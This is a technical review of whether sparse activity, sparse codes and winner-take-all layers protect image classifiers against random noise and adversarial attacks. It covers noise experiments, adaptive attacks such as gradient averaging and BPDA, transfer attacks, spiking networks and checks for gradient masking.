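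## Experiments with random noise

A noise experiment makes random changes at one place in a system, such as the input, the code or the memory that holds the weights, and measures how often the system still gives the right answer. The result is an average for that kind of change at that place. It can show whether a trained network has the tolerance that the counting argument predicts, but not that the network would still give the right answer under the rare changes an attacker looks for.

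### Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks

Ahmad and Scheinkman used convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. One or two convolutional layers feed a hidden layer, and a final layer gives the label. In the sparse versions, each layer before the final one keeps only its k largest outputs. The hidden layer of the larger digit network has 700 units, of which 100 stay on during training, and 30 percent of its incoming weights are non-zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman kept the filter weights dense because making them sparse did not affect the results. At test time, they raised k by 50 percent, which improved accuracy slightly.

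The correction for overused units, called boosting, relies on each unit's duty cycle d, a running average of how often the unit has been among the winners. Before picking the winners, the layer multiplies each unit's output by

```
exp( β × (k/n − d) )
```

Here k/n is the target share of active units and β sets how strong the correction is. With β = 1.5 and a target of 14.3 percent, the factor is 0.59 for a unit that wins half of the time and 1.24 for one that never wins. Boosting affects only which units win, and the winners then output their original values.

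The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The noise turned randomly chosen pixels nearly white. Each network classified every test image at 11 noise levels, from 0 to 50 percent of pixels, giving 110,000 answers. Averaged over ten training runs, the two-layer sparse network got 103,764 right and the two-layer dense network 97,040. The sparse network made about half as many errors, although the dense one was slightly more accurate on clean images (99.31 against 99.09 percent).

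In the second test, Ahmad and Scheinkman mixed white noise into recordings of spoken digits. The sparse network gave 11,233 correct answers and the dense network gave 8,730, although they were nearly equally accurate on clean recordings. An even sparser network gave 10,752, so the additional sparsity brought no gain.

In both tests, the sparse and dense networks faced noise of the same strength. The two speech networks also had the same number of filters and hidden units, so size can't explain the difference in their scores. But the two-layer digit networks differed in size, with 64 filters in the sparse network's second convolutional layer and 30 in the dense network's. Architecture can have a large effect on the score. Adding a second convolutional layer to the dense digit network raised its score from 74,569 to 97,040, more than three times the gain from then making it sparse.

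Even if sparsity caused the whole improvement, the gain against an attacker could be small. For Gaussian noise and a flat decision boundary, cutting an image's error rate from 12 to 6 percent increases the distance to the nearest error by only about a third, from 1.17 to 1.55 standard deviations of the noise. This estimate is rough because the digit noise was not Gaussian and the measured error rates are averages over many images.

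### Which kind of sparsity helped

Ahmad and Scheinkman also replaced some sparse parts of the digit network with dense ones:

| Convolutional activations | Hidden activations | Non-zero hidden weights | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | Dense | 100% | 97,040 |
| Dense | Sparse | 30% | 100,318 |
| Sparse | Dense | 100% | 102,328 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 100% | 100,322 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 30% | 103,764 |
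| Sparse | Dense | 30% | 70,566 |

Sparse activations in the convolutional layers alone provide about four fifths of the full improvement, though the larger number of filters may account for some of it. A sparse hidden layer alone provides about half. The hidden-layer comparison is cleaner because the filters are the same as in the dense network and the hidden layer is smaller (700 units instead of 1,000).

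Sparse weights helped only when activations were also sparse. Sparse hidden weights added about 3,400 correct answers when every layer had sparse activations, but when the hidden activations were dense, sparse weights lowered the total by about 32,000 and produced the worst score of any digit network in the study. Ahmad and Scheinkman see a clear benefit to introducing sparsity "at any level", but the network with sparse weights and dense hidden activations is a counterexample. Its share of non-zero weights is given as 0.3 percent in the paper's text but 30 percent in the list of parameters. At 0.3 percent, each hidden unit would have only about three inputs, which could explain the low score.

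More recent work also suggests that sparse connections don't guarantee noise tolerance. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) compares neurons that collect inputs through sparsely connected branches with "point" neurons, which have no branches. After training on clean images, the point neurons were substantially more accurate under strong noise. Letting the branches draw on broader pools of inputs could restore robustness.

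### A reimplementation on Numenta's forum

On Numenta's public forum, a reader of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper questioned the unequal numbers of filters and asked why the dense digit network had no protection against overfitting. Ahmad replied that the network's high test scores showed no sign of overfitting. He added that dropout, which switches off random units during training, had helped the dense network only a little.

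Another forum user, marty1885, rebuilt the method and posted these accuracies on MNIST with Gaussian noise in the discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper:

| Noise level | Plain network | Dropout | k-winners | k-winners and boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.6% | 77.0% | 71.4% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.8 | 71.7% | 53.8% | 35.8% | 74.2% |

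At a noise level of 0.5, k-winners alone did 28 percentage points worse than the plain network, while k-winners with boosting did 7 points better. Using the units evenly, which boosting encourages, therefore mattered at least as much as sparsity. This fits the counting argument, in which unused units give no protection against false matches.

These results are informal, and some look odd. The accuracy of k-winners alone falls by 27 points between no noise and a level of 0.05, but by less than one point between 0.05 and 0.1. The noisy test may have changed the images in some other way. For example, the posted formula clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, which would alter every image if the networks had trained on a different range. An earlier trial by the same user, apparently with random pixel values instead of Gaussian noise, gave a different ranking. In that trial, k-winners without boosting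 reached 54.8 percent at a noise level of 0.5, and the plain network reached 37.3 percent.

The same user then ran two attacks that repeatedly step in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, k-winners with boosting gave some protection, but dropout gave about as much. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, the sparse network's protection was "barely anything, like 2%", against both noise and attacks. The user found no gradient masking, and adversarial examples made for an ordinary network also fooled the sparse one. The user did not give a perturbation budget in the posts, so the size of the protection on MNIST is unclear.

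### Noise on a finished code

Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom (2026), in *Columnar-Embedder*, added noise to the codes themselves. Their system assigns a binary code to each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network. The final codes have 28 of 1,800 bits on, and an intermediate layer produces sparser codes with 8 of 1,500 on. A simple classifier predicts the node's category from its code. They compared this with node2vec, a standard method that describes each node with 64 real numbers.

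Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom compared sparse codes with node2vec embeddings on two citation networks and a network of Amazon products. They flipped bits in the sparse codes, added Gaussian noise to the embeddings, and measured both kinds of noise by δ, the average loss of similarity between a code and its noisy copy. Without noise, node2vec was slightly more accurate. The sparse codes became more accurate at δ = 0.10 on the citation networks and at 0.20 to 0.30 on the Amazon network. At δ = 0.3, the 8-bit codes led node2vec by 14, 17 and 10 percentage points on the three networks.

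However, the two kinds of noise are not equally harmful at the same δ. Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom also describe δ as the fraction of bits flipped. They presumably mean the fraction of on bits, because flipping 30% of all 1,500 bits (δ = 0.3) would add about 450 false on bits to the eight real ones. If so, noise at δ = 0.3 displaces two or three of the eight.

For node2vec, the same δ corresponds to noise about as long as the vector. Spread over 64 dimensions, this noise typically moves the vector by 13 percent of its length along any one direction. Over 1,500 dimensions, it would be less than 3 percent. A dense code with 1,500 dimensions might therefore tolerate the noise much better than node2vec, and some of the sparse codes' advantage may come from having more dimensions. Comparing sparse and dense codes with the same number of dimensions would separate the effect of sparsity from the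 effect of dimension.

Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom also looked at noise added before the winner-take-all step. Flipping 5 percent of the bits in the 800-bit input layer left the selection of winners unchanged for about 85 percent of nodes. They acknowledge that the system remains brittle to input patterns "engineered to flip column ranking", where a column is a small group of units that compete as one. An attacker could exploit the same weakness near the cutoff in a k-winners layer.

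### Noise in stored hyperdimensional models

Tests of hyperdimensional classifiers often add noise to the memory that stores the model. These classifiers usually use dense vectors. *XL-HD* (Moon, Masum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to create one, which is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension and compare it with 0.5. This turns on about half of the bits.

Wang, Huang and Imani (2023), in *DistHD*, flipped random bits in a stored hyperdimensional classifier and in a deep network with 8-bit weights. With 10 percent of the bits flipped, the quality loss was 32.1 percent for the deep network but only 3.1 percent for a hyperdimensional classifier with 4,000 one-bit dimensions. When the hyperdimensional classifier also used 8-bit numbers, its loss rose to 12.8 percent and its advantage fell from about tenfold to about 2.5-fold, because flipping a leading bit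 can change an 8-bit number drastically. The same flip rate therefore need not mean the same amount of noise when models store numbers in different formats.

*LogHD* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about sparsity, and it points the other way. An earlier method, SparseHD, saves memory by making the stored class vectors sparse. LogHD keeps the vectors at full length but stores fewer of them, each a weighted mixture of several classes. With the same amount of memory, LogHD held its target accuracy at flip rates about 2.5 to 3 times as high as SparseHD did. Yun and colleagues attribute this to random errors averaging out better over more dimensions. The result suggests that the number of dimensions, not sparsity, protects these classifiers. It does not count against a k-winners layer that spreads its activity over many units, because SparseHD's kind of sparsity reduces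 the number of dimensions in use.

Noise in the input also tests the encoder. In *HD3C* (2025), 15 percent noise in medical signals lowered a hyperdimensional classifier's accuracy by only 1.39 percent, so the encoder evidently tolerated random noise of that strength.

### Sparse units from noisy training

Noise can also cause sparsity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct clean data from copies with added Gaussian noise. The data were CIFAR-10 images or another network's internal representations of them. With more noise, fewer units were active on each input, even though the loss contained no explicit penalty for activity.

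A ReLU unit blocks noise when its pre-activation is far below zero and passes noise on when its pre-activation is near or above zero. Training on noisy inputs therefore favours units whose pre-activations are usually far below zero and rise well above it when the units are needed. It also favours units with specialised weights, because noise affects such units less similarly.

The sparsity largely survived when Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise. In a small language model, strong noise during early training cut the share of active units in the three blocks from 17, 18 and 30 percent to 6, 2 and 13 percent, without a significant loss of performance. But networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs level off at both ends, did not become sparse. AlexNet's accuracy on held-out images dropped from 82 to about 62 percent, and much of its apparent sparsity came from units that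 never turned on for any input.

These experiments show that training on random noise can make networks sparse, but they are not evidence that sparsity makes networks tolerate noise. Bricken and colleagues attribute their networks' robustness simply to this training.

A margin large enough to withstand random noise can still be small for an attacker, for the same reason as with a flat decision boundary. If Gaussian noise turns on a first-layer unit in only one of every 740 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can turn it on with a chosen change about one-eighteenth as long as that noise.

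Bricken and colleagues make no claim of adversarial robustness, because noisy training and sparse activations can both cause gradient masking.

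## Attacks on networks with winner-take-all and other discontinuous layers

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) networks of Xiao and colleagues are the central test of whether sparse activity protects a network. Each k-WTA layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, as in Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks. In a convolutional layer, the k largest are chosen across all filters and image positions. Xiao and colleagues set k to a fixed share γ of the outputs and replaced ReLU with this rule throughout standard image classifiers. Training converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less, so to reach γ = 0.1 they started with a larger share and lowered it in small steps, training for two more passes through the data after each step.

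### The reported robustness

Xiao and colleagues ran four gradient-based attacks, including PGD, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried adversarial examples made for a different network. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The third column below gives the lowest accuracy in any of their tests, and the last gives what Tramèr and colleagues found with a better attack:

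| Network | No attack | Xiao and colleagues | Tramèr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA (γ = 0.1), ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA (γ = 0.1), adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0 percent.)

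Before the second set of attacks, k-WTA looked like an easy improvement. It also added 5 and 7.5 percentage points under two other forms of adversarial training. Robust accuracy peaked near γ = 0.1, and both robust and ordinary accuracy fell steeply below that value.

But the defence relied on tiny input changes altering the set of active units, whereas a sparse code tolerates noise because most of the same bits stay on. The theorem that Xiao and colleagues proved about such changes also says how wide a random layer must be. Let m be the number of inputs, and let β be the squared length of the part of the change perpendicular to the input, divided by the squared length of the input itself. With high probability the set of winners changes if the width is at least a constant times

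```
(m / γβ) × log(m / γβ)
```

For m = 3,072, γ = 0.1 and a change about 6 percent as long as the image, roughly the most the budget allows, this comes to more than 100 million units times the unspecified constant. Layers in a ResNet-18, the classifier in the table, typically have at most about 65,000 outputs. The theorem therefore explains a tendency but doesn't prove it for that network. Individual swaps need far less, as in the earlier example of the 40th and 41st units.

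A second theorem explains why these networks can still learn. In a sufficiently wide random layer, any two training inputs that point in different directions activate no units in common, so training can adjust the weights for one image with almost no effect on the other. In practice the sets of active units overlap somewhat, but the ideal case is again the opposite of a noise-tolerant code. Two slightly different photographs of the same cat would share no active units, so a memory that compared their codes would treat them as unrelated.

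### Averaging out the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the original tests used only 20 to 40 attack steps, did not repeat attacks from different starting points, and left out attacks that query the network without using its gradients. They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without reliably moving in the attacker's favour, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

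Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the network's scores along a line through a clean image, changing the image by at most 0.1 percent. The scores stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped to a new level and stayed there until the next jump. A gradient describes the scores only up to the next jump, so following it for a normal-sized attack step is hardly better than guessing. They also suspected that the jumps could create errors where an ordinary network would have been confidently right.

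Their attack replaced the gradient at a single point with an average over the surroundings. At each step they drew Gaussian noise δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, the size of the budget, and used the direction of

```
average over δ of  ½ [ ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ) ]
```

Each average used 20,000 noisy copies of the image. The attack took 100 steps, or about two million gradient calculations per image, compared with 40 for an ordinary 40-step attack. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network to 0 percent and that of the adversarially trained one to 0.16 percent, using inputs that had been within the budget all along.

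An average of gradients does leave something out. It combines the slopes of the flat stretches and ignores the jumps between them. Suppose a loss falls by 0.001 over every interval of length 0.001 and then jumps up by 0.002. It rises in the long run, but its slope is −1 wherever it has one, so averaging any number of slopes still gives −1. An attacker can include the jumps by comparing values of the loss:

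```
average over δ of  δ × [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] / (2σ²)
```

This is the exact gradient of the loss after Gaussian smoothing, even if the loss has jumps. In the example, it is close to +1 when the noise is much wider than 0.001. The difference from averaging slopes matters for binary codes, where the slope between jumps is zero and so the average is too. Averaging slopes was enough for k-WTA, because its winners keep their graded values.

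### Why adversarial training got worse

In the original tests with adversarial training, the k-WTA network had 7 points more robust accuracy than the ReLU network, which had 43.6 percent. The stronger attack reduced the k-WTA network's robust accuracy to 0.16 percent, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. The exact difference between the networks is uncertain because the ReLU figure comes from the weaker tests. But ordinary PGD works well on a ReLU network because its loss function is much smoother, so a better attack would be unlikely to bring that network's accuracy anywhere near 0.16 percent.

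Adversarial training needs an attack that finds damaging inputs. If jumps in the loss keep the attack from finding them, the network trains on mildly altered images that do little harm. It learns to handle those but remains vulnerable to the damaging ones. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several of the defences they tested, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had earlier reported a defence that weakened adversarial training.

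This result shows that keeping a tenth of a layer's units active does not by itself protect a network, even one trained with adversarial training. It is not a direct test of Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks, which are much smaller and also use boosting and sparse weights.

### Attacks without access to the weights

Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether k-WTA might still stop an attacker who cannot see the network's weights. Their attacker has some of the training images and can ask the defended network to label them. The attacker trains an ordinary network on these labels, makes adversarial examples for this copy and submits them to the defended network. With MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

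| Share of training images the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about the same as no defence or slightly worse. They attribute its worse results on CIFAR-10 to its lower accuracy on clean images (87.5 percent, against 92.8 for the undefended network), which they trace to a difference in software. A gap of 5 points on clean images can hardly explain gaps of 24 to 26 points under attack, although other differences between the two implementations may have contributed. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of greyscale pictures of clothing, the two networks were within 6 points of each other under this attack.

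The attacker's copy has no winner-take-all layers, so its gradients are smooth. Its decisions match the defended network's closely enough that many of its adversarial examples work on both. The attack's success depends heavily on how close this match is. When Mahmood and colleagues trained the copy on the original labels, without any queries, the two networks scored almost the same (38.4 and 38.5 percent).

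Xiao and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made for another network, a pre-trained VGG19. The ordinarily trained k-WTA network classified 62.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 18.9 percent for the ReLU network. This gap may not show that the defence works, because the k-WTA network's internal representations may have been further from VGG19's. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50 percent robust accuracy.

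### Smooth substitutes for discontinuous layers

An attacker who does know the weights can replace only the troublesome layer. The method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let h be a layer without a useful derivative and s a smooth function with similar outputs:

```
to compute the network's output:   use h
to compute the gradient:           use h in the forward pass,
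                                   and the slope of s in place of h's
```

The attacker still tests every candidate image on the real network. The attacker uses the substitute only to choose how to change the image, so the substitute need not be very accurate.

Thermometer encoding, an earlier defence, is a simple case. It turns each pixel value into a row of bits, and each bit is on if the value exceeds that bit's threshold. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a pixel of 0.47 becomes 1111000000. Raising the pixel to 0.49 changes no bits, but raising it to 0.52 turns on the fifth. The gradient is zero between thresholds, but an attacker can replace the step at 0.5 with a ramp from 0.4 to 0.6. The ramp's slope of 5 indicates that brightening the pixel would push the fifth bit on.

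Xiao and colleagues note that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to defeat defences of this kind. Xiao and colleagues thought k-WTA would withstand BPDA because they knew of no smooth approximation to it. They argued that even if one existed, an attacker would need to use it in every layer, and its errors would accumulate. Tramèr and colleagues used an averaging attack that needed no smooth substitute for k-WTA, and they leave open whether one would work.

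Stochastic activation pruning makes a layer sparse by randomly dropping units on every run, keeping large activations more often than small ones. A gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, because different units are kept. But the attacker can average the gradients over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. According to Xiao and colleagues, this is why defences that rely on such randomness remain vulnerable. This attack averages over the network's random choices, whereas the attack on k-WTA averaged over random changes to the image.

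Local winner-take-all divides a layer into small groups and keeps the largest output in each, which also makes the layer discontinuous. Xiao and colleagues found k-WTA more robust than local winner-take-all, but the attacks used in that comparison were too weak to establish which is more robust. A stochastic version from 2021 draws the winner of each group at random, favouring larger outputs. A fair test would have to average over those draws and account for the discontinuities.

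### Two defences that borrow from coding

Error-correcting output codes apply the idea of minimum distance to a classifier's labels. Each class gets a binary codeword, several networks each predict some of the bits, and the system returns the class with the nearest codeword. In principle an attacker has to change many bits at once. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57 percent at ε = 0.031.

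Tramèr and colleagues attributed much of this figure to numerically unstable gradients. The code squashed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, normalised the results again and took logarithms a second time. Removing the squashing and the first logarithm and switching to a more stable loss cut accuracy to below 20 percent. They then attacked each image once for every wrong label, repeated this from five random starting points and counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image at any step, which reduced accuracy to below 5 percent.

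The widely spaced codewords did not stop the attack, because one change to the image can shift many output bits at once. Mahmood and colleagues found that under the MIM attack, the same defence did 3 to 18 points worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had at least 25 percent of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, it did an average of 6.8 points better than no defence.

The robust sparse Fourier transform applies sparsity to the input. To remove an attack that changes a few pixels, it describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps only the largest coefficients, and rebuilds an approximate image to classify. The original evaluation reported more than 75 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. This was implausible because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

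That evaluation had used adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, without the filter. Every part of the filter has a usable gradient, so there was no gradient masking to overcome, and Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard few-pixel attack on the filter and classifier together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks are sparse and discontinuous. Each unit adds up its input over several time steps and sends a pulse when the total, called its membrane potential, crosses a threshold. Training already uses a surrogate gradient, one of the smooth substitute slopes described earlier. An attack that uses the same surrogate gradient is a form of BPDA, and its success depends on the surrogate's shape.

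Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the trade-off in choosing the curve. A narrow one imitates the step closely but gives almost no gradient to units far from their thresholds. A wide one reaches more units but describes each of them less accurately. To measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance u from the threshold, they take the share of the curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than u. For the arctangent curve given earlier, this share is

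```
G(u) = (2/π) × arctan( π α |u| / 2 )
```

At a distance of 0.5 from the threshold, G is 0.64 for α = 2 and 0.96 for α = 20. Raising α from 2 to 20 lowers the slope there from 0.29 to 0.04 and raises the slope at the threshold from 1 to 10. The curve for α = 20 is so narrow that the attack depends mostly on the few units close to firing.

No single α suits every unit, so Wang and colleagues' attack sets α separately for each unit, time step and image. It keeps a running average of the unit's distance from its threshold and makes α inversely proportional to that average. For example, holding G at about 0.87 requires an α of about 3.07 divided by the average distance, which gives α = 6.1 for a unit that is typically 0.5 from its threshold and α = 61 for one that is typically 0.05 away.

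Even with better gradients, ordinary PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that adjusts its step size for each pixel according to how much the gradients fluctuate. They tested adversarially trained spiking networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of event-camera recordings. The new attack succeeded substantially more often across training methods, network designs and types of neuron. They conclude that earlier evaluations significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. They presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

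Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, take the simpler precaution of attacking each image through surrogate gradients of several shapes and widths until one succeeds. They warn that attacking with the surrogate used in training, a common practice, can give a false sense of security. Their own training surrogate is a triangle that is zero at distances greater than 1 from the threshold, so an attack through it ignores every neuron beyond that distance.

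Schmolli and colleagues' networks have sparse connections as well as sparse activity, with up to 100 times fewer weights than dense versions, but their robustness comes from adversarial training. Training very sparse spiking networks adversarially from scratch proved infeasible, so the team trained a dense conventional network on adversarial examples, pruned it, converted it into a spiking network and trained it on adversarial examples again. Sparsity saves memory and energy here, but it is difficult to add without losing robustness.

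Some spiking networks appear robust without any defence. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* reports that undefended networks of one design, SEW-ResNet, matched several purpose-built defences, while those of a related design, Spiking-ResNet, did not. Since both are spiking networks, binary activity alone can't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to sparse input gradients and checks their size to rule out gradient masking. A reasonable size shows that the attack received a signal, but because these gradients also pass through a surrogate, the signal may not have pointed towards the nearest error.

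Defences that shrink the surrogate gradient are especially hard to judge. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains a network so that fewer membrane potentials fall in the range where the surrogate has a slope. This may mean that units are harder to switch, or it may only reflect a change of scale. Doubling all of a unit's weights and its threshold doubles the distance between its potential and the threshold, but it also doubles how far any change to the input moves the potential. The unit is as easy to switch as before, yet a surrogate of fixed width gives a weaker gradient. The method of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because α adapts to the scale of each unit.

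Masking can also come from the way a network learns. Some spiking networks learn locally, using fixed random matrices instead of the true derivatives to send error signals back to each layer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds that attacks built on these signals can be ineffective, as one would expect if the random matrices produce gradients that point in the wrong direction. The paper's attack instead computes adversarial gradients in a separate surrogate model. The surrogate is not used in training, so it affects only how well the evaluation can find errors.

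### Checks for gradient masking

The easiest way to check a reported accuracy is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure is too high. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend repeating the attack from several random starting points, which often lowers accuracy by 10 percent or more. Neither step helps much if the gradients are misleading, as with k-WTA, which ten times as many PGD steps did not reliably break.

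Larger budgets can show whether an attack is working, because every defence has to fail at some size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give all of them the same label, which is right for at most 10 percent of images in ten equally common classes. The network with error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40 percent at that budget, so the attack failed on nearly 30 percent of the images, if not more, where plain grey would have worked. The defence's creators had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly as the budget grew.

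Gradient-free search looks for damaging inputs using only the network's scores or labels. If it succeeds more often than a gradient attack with the same budget, the gradients are misleading. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that change a few pixels on two networks trained on adversarial examples from Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack by Zhong and Liu. Sparse-PGD left 75 to 84 percent of inputs unbroken, but a random search left only 35 to 61 percent. On these networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be less useful to change.

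Random search has an advantage here because it keeps a change only if the loss improves, whereas Sparse-PGD accepts every step. In the paper's example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten of those to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while a search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

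Gradient-free search can also fail, particularly where gradients are informative. On one ImageNet classifier, random search failed on 40.3 percent of inputs, while the gradient-based Sparse-PGD failed on 30.5 percent. The paper's own attack uses the gradient to propose changes and the true loss to decide whether to keep them. In 17 of 18 settings, it was stronger than an ensemble of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks or within one percentage point of it.

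The natural way to test a layer with many small jumps is to average gradients over noisy copies of the input. The noise has to be wide enough to span many jumps. For binary units, the attacker should compare loss values instead, since the slopes are zero. If the layer is random, the average should also be taken over its random choices.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence on its own. Masking can make attacks without access to the weights stronger than gradient attacks, and Xiao and colleagues looked for this pattern in k-WTA networks. They found the opposite, as adversarial examples from other networks worked less well than PGD. But both attacks were far from the best available, so comparing them could not show how many damaging inputs both had missed.

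## Attacks on sparse front ends and sparse autoencoders

Every layer of a k-WTA network is discontinuous, and much of its reported robustness came from misleading gradients that made attacks fail. This is less likely with a sparse front end, which passes the input through a sparse encoder and then an ordinary classifier. In most designs, the attacker can still compute useful gradients through the encoder. A sparse autoencoder can similarly encode the activations of a hidden layer. Robustness in these systems would be better evidence that sparsity itself helps.

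### Keeping the largest wavelet coefficients

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proposed a front end that keeps the K strongest of the N wavelet patterns that make up an image and rebuilds the image from them for the classifier. They proved that this reduces the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on linear classifiers with random weights to roughly K/N of its original size.

The classifier's score is w·x, and an attacker who ignores the front end changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With random weights, the effect of this attack spreads evenly, on average, over the N patterns. The front end removes all but K of them, so a share K/N of the effect gets through. The image itself loses nothing if it consists of only K patterns. (This assumes that the attack doesn't change which K coefficients are largest, which requires the gap described earlier.)

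An attacker who knows about the front end can do better. Let Pw be the part of w that lies along the K kept patterns. An input change e shifts the score by (Pw)·e, so the best attack matches the signs of Pw and shifts the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of Pw. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that if the ℓ1 norm of each pattern grows no faster than log N, this shift is still about K/N of the undefended shift, apart from powers of log N. In practice, this means each pattern has to cover few pixels.

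The next table is an illustration, not a published result. It uses random weights of +1/28 or −1/28, as in the earlier encoder, with N = 784 and K = 16 (2 percent):

| Attack | Typical shift in the score |
| --- | --- |
| No front end | 28ε |
| Front end, attacker ignores it | 0.6ε |
| Front end, attacker allows for it, each pattern covers 16 separate pixels | 1.8ε |
| Front end, attacker allows for it, each pattern covers the whole image | 3.2ε |

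Even in the last row the attack loses almost nine tenths of its effect, but the reduction is closer to √(K/N) than to K/N.

A trained classifier may benefit less, because its weights are not random. Training tends to put weight on patterns that the images contain, and the front end keeps those same patterns. In the K/N result, the front end protects the classifier by discarding directions in which an attacker could push, which has little to do with the noise tolerance of sparse codes. A dense code made of K fixed patterns would discard just as many directions, although it couldn't choose different patterns for different images.

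Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the front end on MNIST. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s was 98.64 percent accurate without an attack and 0.25 percent accurate under an attack with ε = 0.1. With a front end that kept 2 percent of the coefficients, its accuracy was 98.37 percent when the attacker ignored the front end and 95.37 percent when the attacker took it into account.

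Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then tested a four-layer convolutional network on all ten digits, with ε = 0.2 and 3.5 percent of the coefficients kept. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 5.12 percent without the defense and 61.04 percent with it. On unattacked images, the defense lowered accuracy only from 99.31 to 98.97 percent. The attacks were adaptive. The researchers tried three ways of passing gradients through the front end, including BPDA with a slope of 1, and reported the most damaging one for each attack.

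The 61 percent accuracy is probably still too high, because two improvements to the attack each lowered the figure and another might lower it further. A gradient attack using BPDA from a single start left accuracy at about 75 percent, whether it took 100 steps or 1,000. Repeating the attack from 100 random starts lowered this to 64.62 percent, and better gradients lowered it to 61.04. Accounting for the front end carelessly can also weaken an attack. At large budgets, the attack on the linear classifier that accounted for the front end did worse than the one that ignored it, because its perturbation changed which coefficients the front end kept. Recomputing the set of kept coefficients after every step fixed this.

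MNIST is an easy case because its images are nearly black and white and have large empty areas, so the result does not show that the same front end would protect a classifier of colour photographs.

### Sparse principal components

Steunou and colleagues tested sparse weights instead of sparse codes. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces an image with r weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA does the same but sets most of the weights to zero. Neither method sets any of the r sums to zero, so both codes are dense.

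For a linear classifier with weights u on top of the components, the conditions given earlier also yield a certified radius for each image. The rows of the matrix W are the components. If the score starts at a distance m from the decision threshold, the label is safe up to

```
ℓ∞ radius = m / (ℓ1 norm of Wᵀu)
ℓ2 radius = m / (ℓ2 norm of Wᵀu)
```

The norm in each denominator is called the dual of the norm that limits the attack. These radii are exact if we ignore the limits on pixel values, because the worst change of that size reaches the threshold.

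Zeros in W shrink the ℓ1 norm of Wᵀu only if the rows together concentrate on fewer pixels or their contributions cancel more. This is because every row has length 1, so setting some weights to zero makes the others larger.

In the MNIST experiments, each sparse component used about 39 of the 784 pixels (5 percent). With 100 components, each pixel has about five non-zero weights. If the weights and a vector u of length 1 are random, the ℓ1 norm of Wᵀu is about 22, the same as for dense orthogonal components. The certificate alone therefore gives no reason to expect sparse components to do better. Trained components are not random, however, and computing their radii would show whether the sparse ones have larger radii than dense ones.

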